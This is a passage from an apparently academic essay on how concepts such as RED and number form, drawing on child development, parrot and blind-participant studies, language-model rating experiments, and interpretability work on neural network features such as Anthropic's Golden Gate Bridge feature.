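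Debi Roberson and colleagues (2004) followed young children in England and among the Himba of Namibia for three years. English has eleven basic colour terms and the Himba language has five. Before the children knew these terms, those in both places tended to misremember a colour as one that looked similar. As they learned the terms, their memory errors increasingly followed the colour boundaries of their own language. Learning the words therefore changed how the children remembered colours, but it may not have changed the colour groups Skelton found, because a child could keep her early perceptual group and form a second, verbal category beside it.

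Researchers have had a similar debate about animals. Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz (1993) showed three- and four-month-old infants twelve photographs of cats, two at a time. When the infants then saw a new cat beside a dog, they looked longer at the dog. Infants who had first seen dogs did not look longer at a cat shown beside a new dog. The photographed dogs varied more than the cats, so a cat's features could fall within the range those infants had already seen. Robert French and colleagues later reversed this asymmetry by choosing pictures in which the cats varied more, which suggests that the infants were tracking the range of visible features.

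Jean Mandler considers such groups merely perceptual. She thinks infants form concepts by a separate process that picks out what things do, such as starting to move by themselves. She and Laraine McDonough found that 9- and 11-month-olds treated toy birds and toy aeroplanes as different kinds, although both had outstretched wings. In another study, they pretended to give a toy dog a drink, and 14-month-olds then tended to offer a drink to other toy animals but not to vehicles.

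Quinn and Eimas reply that one process is enough, because a child's perceptual category becomes richer as she learns that its members drink, sleep and have hearts. David Rakison and George Butterworth (1998) found some support for this reply. When they removed the legs from toy animals and the wheels from toy vehicles, toddlers stopped separating the two kinds, so the toddlers may have relied on visible parts more than Mandler thought.

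Quinn and Eimas hold that the later connections add to a representation the infant already has, while Mandler holds that they belong to a new one. The drinking experiment doesn't show which account is right, because both can explain why a child expects animals, but not cars, to drink.

### A list of number words

Number words fit the opposite order better. Susan Carey argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of words that have an order but hardly any other meaning, much as they learn "eeny, meeny, miny, mo".

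Karen Wynn studied what comes next by asking children to hand over a certain number of toys. Children tend to pass through the following stages:

| Child's stage | Asked for one | Asked for two | Asked for six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recites the list only | a handful | a handful | a handful |
| Knows "one" | 1 | a handful | a handful |
| Knows "two" | 1 | 2 | a handful |
| Understands counting | 1 | 2 | 6 |

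Children typically know "one" by about two and a half, spend several months on each of the next words, and understand counting at about three and a half or four. After learning "three", or sometimes "four", they no longer learn the words one by one. Carey proposes that the child, who can already keep track of up to three or four objects without counting, notices that each next word in the part of the list she understands goes with one more object. The child then extends the pattern to the rest of the list: if a word names *n* things, the next word names *n* + 1. On this account, the list gives her places for FIVE and SIX before she has either concept.

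Some of the links even have logical content. Wynn tested children who knew the exact meaning of "one" but not of any larger number word. She showed them a picture of one fish and a picture of several. When she asked for "four", for example, they chose the picture with several fish. They knew that "four" excludes one before they knew exactly how many it means, which is close to the kind of incompatibility that Brandom requires.

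Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the evidence a child has also fits other patterns. Her list of number words might start again after ten, as the days of the week do after Sunday. To choose the right pattern, she must already have some idea of how numbers continue. Kathryn Davidson and colleagues (2012) found that many children who can hand over six toys don't know that a box of five becomes a box of six when someone adds one toy. These children may learn a counting procedure first and grasp the principle behind it only later.

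An atomist has trouble describing "six" as a concept that acquired links, because a child learns the word's place in the counting list before she learns its exact meaning. The atomist can reply that the child has only a word at first, and that the concept SIX begins when she connects the word with sets of six. For "two", the connection looks more like an addition to an existing concept, because the child hands over two toys both before and after she understands counting.

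### What Alex learned to connect

Pepperberg trained her parrot Alex by letting him watch two people. One asked the other about an object and handed it over for a right answer, or scolded and hid it after a wrong one. The two people sometimes swapped roles, and Alex could join in. According to Nelson, Alex first learned "three" and "four" as parts of the names of shapes, such as "three-corner" for a triangle. When he called a wooden triangle "three wood", a trainer held up three pieces of wood, said "here's three wood", and asked about the triangle again. He learned "two" and "five" from sets of objects first, and Pepperberg then tested him on shapes with two and five corners.

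Alex went on to name the size of sets of up to six objects with 78.9% accuracy. The objects did not have to be familiar or arranged in a pattern. Pepperberg also reversed the question by showing him a mixed tray and asking, for example, what colour the set of six was. He was right 87.9% of the time without training on this task, and made no mistakes in the first ten trials. Some young children can say how many marbles there are but cannot hand over the number someone asks for, so being able to name the size of a set does not guarantee being able to pick out a set of a given size. When no set on the tray had the number she named, Alex began to answer "none", without having been taught to do so in this task.

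He could also compare objects. In a 1987 study, Pepperberg showed him two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer "colour", "shape" or "material", so guessing would have been right about a third of the time. He scored about 77% with familiar objects and 85% when at least one was new. If he was shown a red square and a red triangle and asked "What's same?", he had to notice that both were red and answer "colour".

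Pigeons can seem to have SAME and DIFFERENT too. Edward Wasserman and colleagues trained them to peck one button for 16 identical icons and another for 16 different ones, and they transferred this to new icons. But with only two different icons, the pigeons tended to respond as if they were the same. One explanation is that they were measuring how varied the display was. Its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

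where *pᵢ* is the share of icons of type *i*. Entropy is 0 for identical icons and 4 for 16 different ones, but only 1 for two different icons, which is nearer to the "same" displays. This measure alone would not have told Alex whether two objects shared a colour or a shape.

Nelson argues that Alex meets Brandom's standard. He admits that the colour and shape labels would not convince an inferentialist, because calling one object both "red" and "square" doesn't show that Alex knows what either label implies or excludes. He relies on the number tasks instead, and on Frege's observation that nobody can answer "How many?" without knowing how many of *what*. A deck can be one pack or 52 cards. "There are exactly two red things" has this structure, where R*x* means that *x* is red:

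∃*x*∃*y* [R*x* ∧ R*y* ∧ *x* ≠ *y* ∧ ∀*z* (R*z* → (*z* = *x* ∨ *z* = *y*))]

Nelson thinks that to answer "two", Alex had to pick out the red things, keep them apart and leave none out. Alex didn't need to know any logic to do this. He could go from a colour to its number and from a number to its colour. Nelson takes this to show that Alex understood both when to apply a number word and what follows from applying it.

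Nelson considers the objection that Alex was reading his questioners' body language, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped his hoof until the questioner relaxed, but Alex had to produce a particular word. Pepperberg also mixed different kinds of question and used listeners who could not see the object. To the objection that Alex had too few links to have concepts, Nelson answers that Brandom needs a threshold between some links and all of them, and must not base it simply on what human adults can do.

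These are good replies, but a more serious difficulty is that a program with a colour filter and a counter could answer both of Pepperberg's questions. Frege's formula gives the content of the answer "two" but doesn't describe how Alex reached it. If a parrot learned that a box held exactly two keys, saw someone take out two, and stopped looking for more, that would be better evidence of inference. Alex's use of "none" comes closer to this than his other answers, because he had to reject every set on the tray.

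Connecting corners with sets probably changed something in Alex. He had applied "three" to the parts of one object and came to apply it to several objects. He may have widened one representation or formed another that he expressed with the same word, and his scores don't show which.

### Following one child

To decide between the two sides, a study would have to follow the same children from about six months to five years of age. Researchers would first map which hues each child groups as red. They would then record when the child learns the word "red" and when she starts to draw inferences, such as that a red thing is not green.

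The most informative test would come when she first learns something about red things in general. Suppose she tastes two red sweets from a new packet, finds both sour, and then chooses among sweets of many hues. If she avoids exactly the hues she grouped together as a baby, including shades she has never tasted, she has attached the lesson to a representation that was already general, as atomists would expect. If she avoids only close matches, and the range settles into a stable category as she learns more about red things, the links have helped to form the category. Teaching the extra links earlier to a randomly chosen group of children would show whether the links caused the change or the children had just grown older.

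Sellars could accept the first result and still deny that the baby had a concept. He could say that her response stayed the same but gained a new status when she learned to give reasons, just as a person's signature becomes binding when they come of age. No study of the child could refute that claim, because it no longer predicts anything about how her representation develops.

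## What people and machines know of colours and actions they have never experienced

Most children see red things while they are learning the word "red", so it is hard to tell how much of their concept RED comes from sight and how much from hearing other people talk. Researchers can separate the two by studying people who have never seen a colour, people who have never had hands, and models trained only on text. If concepts consist of stored traces of perception, as Barsalou argues, all three groups should lack some concepts or have poorer versions of them.

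### Sorting animals by appearance

John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds "yellow" and still believe that the word described their texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) is one of the studies in which Marina Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have tested what blind people know. Twenty adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put them in the same pile, and then correlated the two groups' counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

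| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Agreement among sighted people in describing their piles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The last column uses Simpson's diversity index, the chance that two descriptions picked at random are the same. If *nᵢ* of *N* descriptions use the word *i*, the index is

*D* = Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

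For example, if four people describe a pile as "white" and a fifth as "pale", *D* is 12/20, or 0.6.

The sighted participants made piles such as a white one with polar bears, sheep and swans, and a pink one with pigs and flamingos. The blind participants' piles showed no such groups. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because colour was the easiest of the three to describe.

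Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Their participants' answers fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said that hippos have skin. 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish do, compared with 20% of the sighted. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This kind of inference does not work for colour, because polar bears, sheep and swans have little in common except being white.

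However, people may rarely mention a colour even if it is easy to describe. They seldom say that elephants are grey, for example. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) analysed subtitles in reply to the study, and argued that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, the low figure for colour reflects what the blind participants had heard rather than a limit on what language can teach. Kim and colleagues also could not rule out an explanation suggested by Locke, that a sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can apply the word to her memory of white, while a blind person can only connect the two words.

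### Predicting which things share a colour

The same laboratory's next study tested more than connections between words. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought two lemons probably would and two cars probably would not. They also thought two stop signs probably would, because a stop sign's colour helps it do its job. As a check, the researchers asked how likely two people were to use an object in the same way. Both groups rated artefacts higher than natural things on this question, so they were not just rating natural things highly on every question.

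The researchers then described natural things and artefacts that they invented, so nobody could have learned their colours from experience or conversation. The results were nearly the same as for real objects. Blind participants had been somewhat less confident than sighted participants that real natural things of one kind would match in colour, but this difference disappeared for the invented ones. Seeing lemons may have made sighted people more confident about lemons without giving them a better understanding of why natural things of one kind tend to share a colour.

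Blind people still know fewer facts about the colours of particular things. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that all the sighted participants in the earlier research, but only about half of the blind ones, called bananas yellow and polar bears white. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concludes, contrary to what Locke expected, that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it.

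Hauptman and colleagues extended the result by asking 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various artefacts were likely to have. The artefacts came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Both groups expected more colours when being colourful would help the object serve its purpose. A separate group's ratings of how useful many colours would be for each object correlated with the estimates of both sighted (0.84) and blind (0.82) participants. A blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention. A sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful.

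Blind people also share many of sighted people's looser associations with colours. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2021) asked blind and sighted people to place colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe, and the two groups gave similar answers. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) studied how such associations, for example of red with "hot" and blue with "cold", could be learned from language. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also judge red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Seeing colours may therefore strengthen associations that people can also learn from language.

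Blind adults do not seem to process colour words as simply abstract. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, words like "rainbow" produce different patterns of brain activity in blind adults than either abstract words like "freedom" or words for things they can perceive, like "rain".

These results are strong evidence that someone can have the inferential links of RED without ever having seen red. They are weaker evidence against Barsalou, who could say that blind people have a different concept, made of traces from their other senses and from language. But he would then have to explain why that concept supports nearly the same predictions about unfamiliar objects as the sighted concept.

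### Actions that people cannot perform

Seeing someone wave activates parts of the observer's motor system, and some psychologists think people recognise actions by unconsciously imitating them. If so, people born without arms should have trouble recognising a wave. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza ran eight experiments with people born with absent or very short arms. Despite some variation between individuals, these participants recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements as efficiently as other people.

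A later study, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, again found no difference when participants without arms watched people miming manual actions. But when they saw only moving points of light, they were less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions. Imitation therefore seems to help people recognise an action when they have little visual information, but they can usually recognise actions without it. This is close to Mahon and Caramazza's view that motor information enriches an abstract concept. However, people without arms can still act with their legs and mouths, and many use their feet for tasks that others do by hand, so they may know a lot about grasping from their own experience.

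In another well-known study, published in 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from themselves. People answered faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described, such as towards the body for "Open the drawer." This suggested that they used their motor systems to understand the sentence.

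Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2022) repeated a version of this experiment in 18 laboratories, following a plan registered in advance. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. The effect had been among the best behavioural evidence that motor system activity does more than accompany understanding. One failed replication does not refute the theory, however, because understanding might use the motor system without changing how fast people move.

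### Rating words without a body

Early work on sensory knowledge in language models was mostly about colour. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models arranged colour words somewhat as people perceive the colours. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few colour names paired with their numerical codes, and the largest model could then name the colours for other codes. But these studies used small sets of words, and Loyola and colleagues have since found only a weak match with human perception.

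Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested many more kinds of knowledge. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. Seven dimensions do not directly concern the senses or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measure how much people experience something through a particular sense, including the sense of the body's internal state. The other five measure how much they experience it through actions with a part of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

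Individual people differ in their ratings, so Xu and colleagues used agreement between people as their standard. For each dimension, they tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
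| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM (text only) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The totals fall from 16 out of 28 to 4 out of 24 and then 2 out of 20. All four models are several generations old, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were. When they compared the overall arrangement of words within each group of dimensions, OpenAI's models matched people least closely on the motor dimensions. For Google's models, the sensory and motor results did not clearly differ.

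Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may be poor because motor knowledge depends more on having a body, or because people write less about what their legs and torsos do. If the second explanation is right, a text-only model could do better with more suitable text. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that further training on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improves models' ratings. That training gives a model no new senses, so poor ratings do not show that it needs a body to improve.

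Good ratings do not show that a model has had any experience. GPT-4 met the human standard on touch and on hand and arm actions, although it has no skin or hands. For one dimension, the model had to rate how exciting "human beings" think each word is. A model could therefore answer well by predicting what people would say, just as someone who dislikes roller coasters can predict that others will call them fun.

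### Finding the word for a description

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to name things from descriptions, like a dictionary in reverse, instead of using ratings. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, they gave LLaMA3-70B one or more examples of a description followed by the right word, then a new description. For instance, the model should answer "moon" to both a description of a bright round object in the night sky and a description of the Earth's natural satellite. It gave the exact word expected 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24.

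The researchers also tested whether the model was just copying from its examples. They paired a description with a wrong label and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other things, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so its answer for this description depended on how the others were matched to their words.

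They then measured how similar the model's internal activity was for descriptions of different things. With more examples, these similarities settled into a stable arrangement. The arrangement formed with one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the one formed with 120 examples, and the arrangement formed with 24 had a correlation of 0.97 with it. Among 66 other models, those whose arrangements were closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on tests of language and reasoning.

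The model's similarity scores also correlated with people's judgements of how similar pairs of words are (0.78), much more strongly than those of an older method based on word vectors (0.46). In a harder test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and chosen the odd one out. The model's scores predicted 52.4% of their choices, compared with a third for guessing. Some of the other choices are unpredictable because people disagree with one another, but others may depend on colours and shapes that are obvious in a picture and rarely mentioned in text.

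This study gives better evidence than the ratings do that a text-only model has connected its category representations with one another. It does not show that a person would use the same connections to reason about an unfamiliar thing. All the objects were ordinary and have often been described, so the model may have learned many of the similarities from those descriptions.

### What images and robot arms add

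If a model that already knows the word "red" is trained on images, it might only learn to link the word to pictures of red things, or the training might also change how its representation of red relates to its other representations. Xu, Peng and colleagues asked all their questions in text, so an advantage that came from images would be evidence that these relations had changed.

They did find an apparent advantage from training on images. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. The models trained on images tended to improve most on the dimensions where people's ratings correlated most closely with their ratings for vision. This closeness to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI models, but only 26% for the Google models. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of the study by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023),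 reports that the correlation between the models' and people's ratings of how easy things are to imagine rose from 0.26 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. For actions with the feet and legs, the correlation rose only from 0.38 to 0.58.

But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images. It also reached the human standard on taste, which GPT-3.5 did not, although people's ratings for taste hardly correlate with their ratings for vision. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) tested GPT models on judgements about colours, sounds and tastes, and found that GPT-4's visual training did not necessarily improve its visual judgements in particular. Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained on images. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text, while Xu and colleagues treat GPT-4 as trained on images too. A version that accepts only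 text might still have learned from images, and OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show whether it did.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that text already contains a lot of sensory information, which blurs the boundary between linguistic and sensory knowledge. If people have written thousands of times that ripe tomatoes are red, pictures of tomatoes may show a model something it has already learned from text. Images should make more difference for facts that people rarely write down, such as exactly how the red of a brick differs from that of a tomato.

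There is less evidence about action. Engineers build many robot-control models by further training a text-and-image model on recordings of robots. Danny Driess and colleagues (2025) found that attaching a new module for movement and training everything together could make the robot worse at using what the original model had learned. They got better results by preventing the new module's training signal from changing the original network. So learning to act can change a model's existing representations without improving them. The study measured the robots' performance, not whether a representation of grasping became more like a person's.

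### Telling inference from repetition

The studies of blind people show that people can do much of what they do with RED without ever having seen red, but not that they could do it without a body. Blind people eat tomatoes, stop at crossings and know what it is like to want a child's attention. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* investigates how touch may make up for missing vision in the meanings of their words. Touch cannot tell them what colour something is, but bodily experience may still help them understand why its colour would matter. A text-only model has had none of these experiences, so it is a better test of whether concepts need a body, if we can find out what its answers are based on.

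In Hauptman and colleagues' study, GPT-4 also gave more colours to things that are supposed to be colourful. The researchers calculated the difference in the number of colours within each pair of objects, such as the fairy tale book and the manual. GPT-4's differences correlated with the blind participants' (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted participants' (0.23). This suggests that GPT-4 and the blind participants relied partly on the same source, presumably language. But GPT-4's estimate for scrapbooking tape was far higher than expected from the human answers. It began its explanation for the manual with "Most I've seen", a phrase it could have learned only from people who had seen manuals. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 was reasoning about what colours are for or using its much larger memory for text.

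A better test would use invented objects and change only one fact about them. Suppose the people of an island carry clay discs called tavs, which can be red, green or blue. In one version of the story, a tav's colour shows which family owns it and its pattern is decoration. In the other, the pattern shows the family and the colour is decoration. Researchers could then ask whether two tavs from the same family are likely to match in colour. The two versions contain the same words, so a model that relied on which words usually occur together should give similar answers to both. A model that reasoned about why things have colours should answer yes only for the first version. Researchers could give the same stories to blind and sighted people, and use many stories with different wording.

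Passing this test would be evidence of inference, but would not show what sight or action contributes. To find that out, researchers would have to train several copies of one model on the same text, after removing any mention of what colour certain objects are and how people handle them. One copy would get no further training. Each of the others would also be trained on one of three things: pictures with the right captions, the same pictures with the captions shuffled, or recordings of a robot handling things. The researchers would then ask every copy, in text, about objects that had not appeared in any of the pictures or recordings.

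| Result | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| All the copies do equally well | Sight and action add facts about particular things, but do not change how the model generalises |
| Only the copy with correct captions does better on colour | Seeing changes how the model represents colours in general |
| Both copies with pictures do equally better on colour | The advantage comes from extra training or from the words in the captions |
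| Only the copy with robot recordings does better on handling | Action teaches something that the text and pictures did not |

*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* recommends a similar approach with human learners, in which researchers control how often colours and concepts occur together. Small models would be enough for a first attempt, and the researchers would know exactly what each one was trained on, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on.

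## How far category representations in neural networks are connected and used

An image classifier trained to label fire engines may become sensitive to red even if "red" is not one of its labels. Researchers therefore look for categories in a network's hidden layers, the ones between the picture and the output. Even if they find a category representation of red there, it might have no effect on the network's answers, or it might affect them without being connected to representations of anything else.

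### Looking for red in an image classifier

Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, reviews three ways of finding a category in a hidden layer. In network dissection, people first outline the objects, colours and materials in a set of photographs. Researchers then check whether a unit is most active in the same regions. They divide the area the two regions share by the area that at least one of them covers:

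overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

A network trained only to recognise scenes turned out to have units that responded to aeroplanes, which help to identify airfields and hangars.

In feature visualisation, a program gradually changes a picture until it activates a unit as strongly as possible, and people then interpret the picture. In the third method, researchers collect examples of a category, such as red pictures, along with random other pictures, and find the direction in a layer's activity that best separates the two sets. They can then test how strongly that direction affects a label. Using this method, Been Kim and colleagues found that a classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines.

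All three methods identify a category by some of its instances, which may fit other categories equally well. For example, a region that shows an aeroplane also shows a tube with wings. Network dissection is further limited to the categories people have outlined. If these include RED but not WARM COLOUR, a unit that responds to warm colours may be labelled "red".

Räz concludes that networks seem able to represent some inferential relations, but that our ability to identify their concepts is severely limited. His evidence for these relations is that a network can use one internal category for several labels. For example, it could use FUR for both "cat" and "dog". This sharing is weaker than the inferential integration Brandom requires, because FUR only helps to determine when a label applies.

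Räz also suggests that categories in a network may depend on one another because they compete for limited space. He compares them to colour words. When a language has more colour terms, the boundaries between all of them shift. If networks work similarly, training a classifier to recognise pink things could change its representation of red. Such dependence would not be an inference from one category to another, and Räz admits that researchers know little about whether it happens.

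### Why responding to aeroplanes is not enough

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must alter how the network handles those instances.

He argues that single units do badly on both conditions. The best-known study using network dissection counted a unit as a detector if its region and the outlined region had an overlap of just 0.04, measured as the area they shared divided by the area they covered together. Two regions of 100 pixels each would need to share only 8 pixels (8/192 is about 0.042). Even the best examples had an overlap of only about 0.3. One network had up to 37 units that counted as aeroplane detectors.

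In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably make little difference. This doesn't follow, because if the units carry similar information, the remaining ones could compensate when one is removed, and removing all 37 might reduce accuracy much more. But it would still be misleading to call any one of them the network's representation of aeroplanes.

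Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn human concepts and spread them over many units. Engineers can often reuse part of a trained network for a new task, which suggests that it has learned something general. But networks also rely on patterns that people do not use. For example, adding noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label an image of a panda as a gibbon.

### Tests based on Fodor's conditions

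Lovering and Pavlick avoided some of these problems by making their own pictures. Each picture showed ovals, rectangles or polygons with clean or fuzzy edges, arranged horizontally, vertically or in a ring. This gave 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 classes with invented names. A "dax", for instance, had clean-edged ovals arranged horizontally. They tested five image networks, three of which other researchers had already trained on large image collections.

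| Test | What Lovering and Pavlick did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the names follow the right visible properties? | Changed one property of a picture at a time | About 98% correct |
| Is a property represented in the same way in different classes? | Trained a probe on some classes and used it on others | About 75% correct after very narrow training, and better after broader training |
| Can one property be removed without the others? | Erased the arrangement from the network's activity and used probes to look for shape and edges | Mostly yes |
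| Does the network use the property to name the class? | Erased the arrangement and checked whether the network could still tell apart classes that differed only in arrangement | It could, so all five networks failed |

They also made a version in which colour was a misleading clue. Even when 99% of the daxes in training were red, the three previously trained networks named 75% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The networks had mostly not learned to treat redness as part of what makes something a dax.

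The second and third tests provide some evidence of combinatorial structure, since a probe could find HORIZONTAL with either OVAL or RECTANGLE. The fourth test does not show that the networks used this structure. A network may have formed a separate, indivisible state for the whole combination, of the kind Evans described, and named the class from that.

But the erasure method may also have been at fault, because it removed only the most obvious direction for each property, and repeating it damaged the other properties too. Lovering and Pavlick then examined the networks layer by layer. Probes could detect the parts in earlier layers than the whole combination, but until the last layer, mistakes about the parts in a particular picture mostly did not predict mistakes about the whole. Lovering and Pavlick hoped that better tools would settle the question. Researchers have since developed other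 ways of changing a network's internal activity, and some of the clearest results come from language models.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A language model can represent more features than it has units, by using directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It means that a unit may take part in representing many unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a small number of directions at a time:

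*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *h* is the model's activity, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is that feature's strength. Training penalises errors in rebuilding *h* and high total feature strength, so most strengths are zero for any given token.

The model was Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at a time. The features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity at the layer studied, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

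According to Anthropic, one feature became active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Pictures of the bridge also activated it, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text. Different kinds of input about the same thing therefore activate the feature, which is what an atomist would look for, but this by itself is neither inferential nor combinatorial integration.

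To check that the feature was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues had another model rate about 1,000 cases in which it was active. The text was about the bridge when the feature was strongly active, but sometimes about other bridges or tourist attractions when it was weakly active. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active, so its name gives a false sense of security. A contributor to the discussion suggested ignoring activity below about half the maximum. That would make the name more accurate, but we would then need to know whether weak activity affects the rest of the model's computation.

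Steering showed that the feature could affect what the model wrote. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model's answers began to focus on the bridge when researchers turned the feature up. With the feature fixed at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge, and mentioned its orange colour, towers and cables.

This is the kind of causal evidence that Lovering and Pavlick did not find in their fourth test, but such an extreme setting may not show what the feature normally does. A more informative test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model could still answer questions about the bridge but not about other bridges. The steered answer is also only weak evidence of inferential integration. The model connected the bridge with its colour and towers, but it did not infer from being a computer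 program that it could not be a bridge.

### Whether such features amount to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features like this one can give a model a form of conceptual understanding. They assume that understanding is a matter of grasping connections. Applied to RED, the conditions they discuss are as follows:

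1. The feature connects varied inputs, such as "scarlet", "the colour of blood" and a photograph of a fire engine.
2. It is specific, so that it responds most strongly to red and not to any bright colour.
3. The model uses it, and this use helps to explain the model's success with questions about red.
4. It can apply wrongly, which requires a standard of correctness.
5. It connects with other features, such as those for scarlet and colour.

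Steering supports the third condition. For the fourth, the paper considers both assessment by other people and the view that training gives a feature a function. The fifth condition is the closest to inferential integration, and the paper explains how a language model could meet it.

In each layer of a language model, one part gathers information from earlier tokens and another processes the result at the current token. The second part can combine features, for example by activating a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge when GOLDEN GATE and BRIDGE are both active. It can also recall information through learned weights between features. In a simplified example, a positive weight from SCARLET to RED would make RED more active when SCARLET was active, and a negative weight from RED to GREEN would make GREEN less active when RED was active. Beckmann and Queloz describe similar negative links that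 let a model represent that the Golden Gate Bridge is not in Los Angeles.

Such weights could support both the inferences RED allows and those it rules out. But two features might also be linked only because certain words often occur together. One test is whether the link works in only one direction, since everything scarlet is red but not everything red is scarlet. Researchers could activate each feature in turn and check whether the model infers the other category in sentences unlike those in its training data.

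Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding. The first, conceptual understanding, includes links such as the one between CAT and MAMMAL. The second, understanding of the state of the world, includes facts such as the Golden Gate Bridge being in San Francisco. A model seems to retrieve both kinds of link through the same sort of weights, so looking inside it does not solve Quine's problem of separating truths of meaning from well-established facts. Beckmann and Queloz leave that problem aside.

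The third tier is principled understanding, in which a model replaces many memorised facts with a general procedure. For example, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, where 112 + 2 is 1. At first it memorised the sums in its training data. Much later, it began to answer new ones correctly. The researchers found that it was treating numbers as angles and adding them with identities such as this one:

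cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

This procedure works for pairs of numbers the network has never encountered, so the network can combine numbers freely, though only for one kind of sum. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model can keep using memorised answers and crude rules of thumb alongside such procedures. We therefore have to ask how the model performs a particular task, because a general verdict could be wrong about many of the things it does.

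### Keeping the red with the lime

Having several features active at once is not enough for combinatorial integration. Suppose a model represents "The lime is red and the tomato is round" by adding up the directions for its four main words:

*v*(lime) + *v*(red) + *v*(tomato) + *v*(round)

"The lime is round and the tomato is red" would give the same total. The model would represent that something was red but not which thing.

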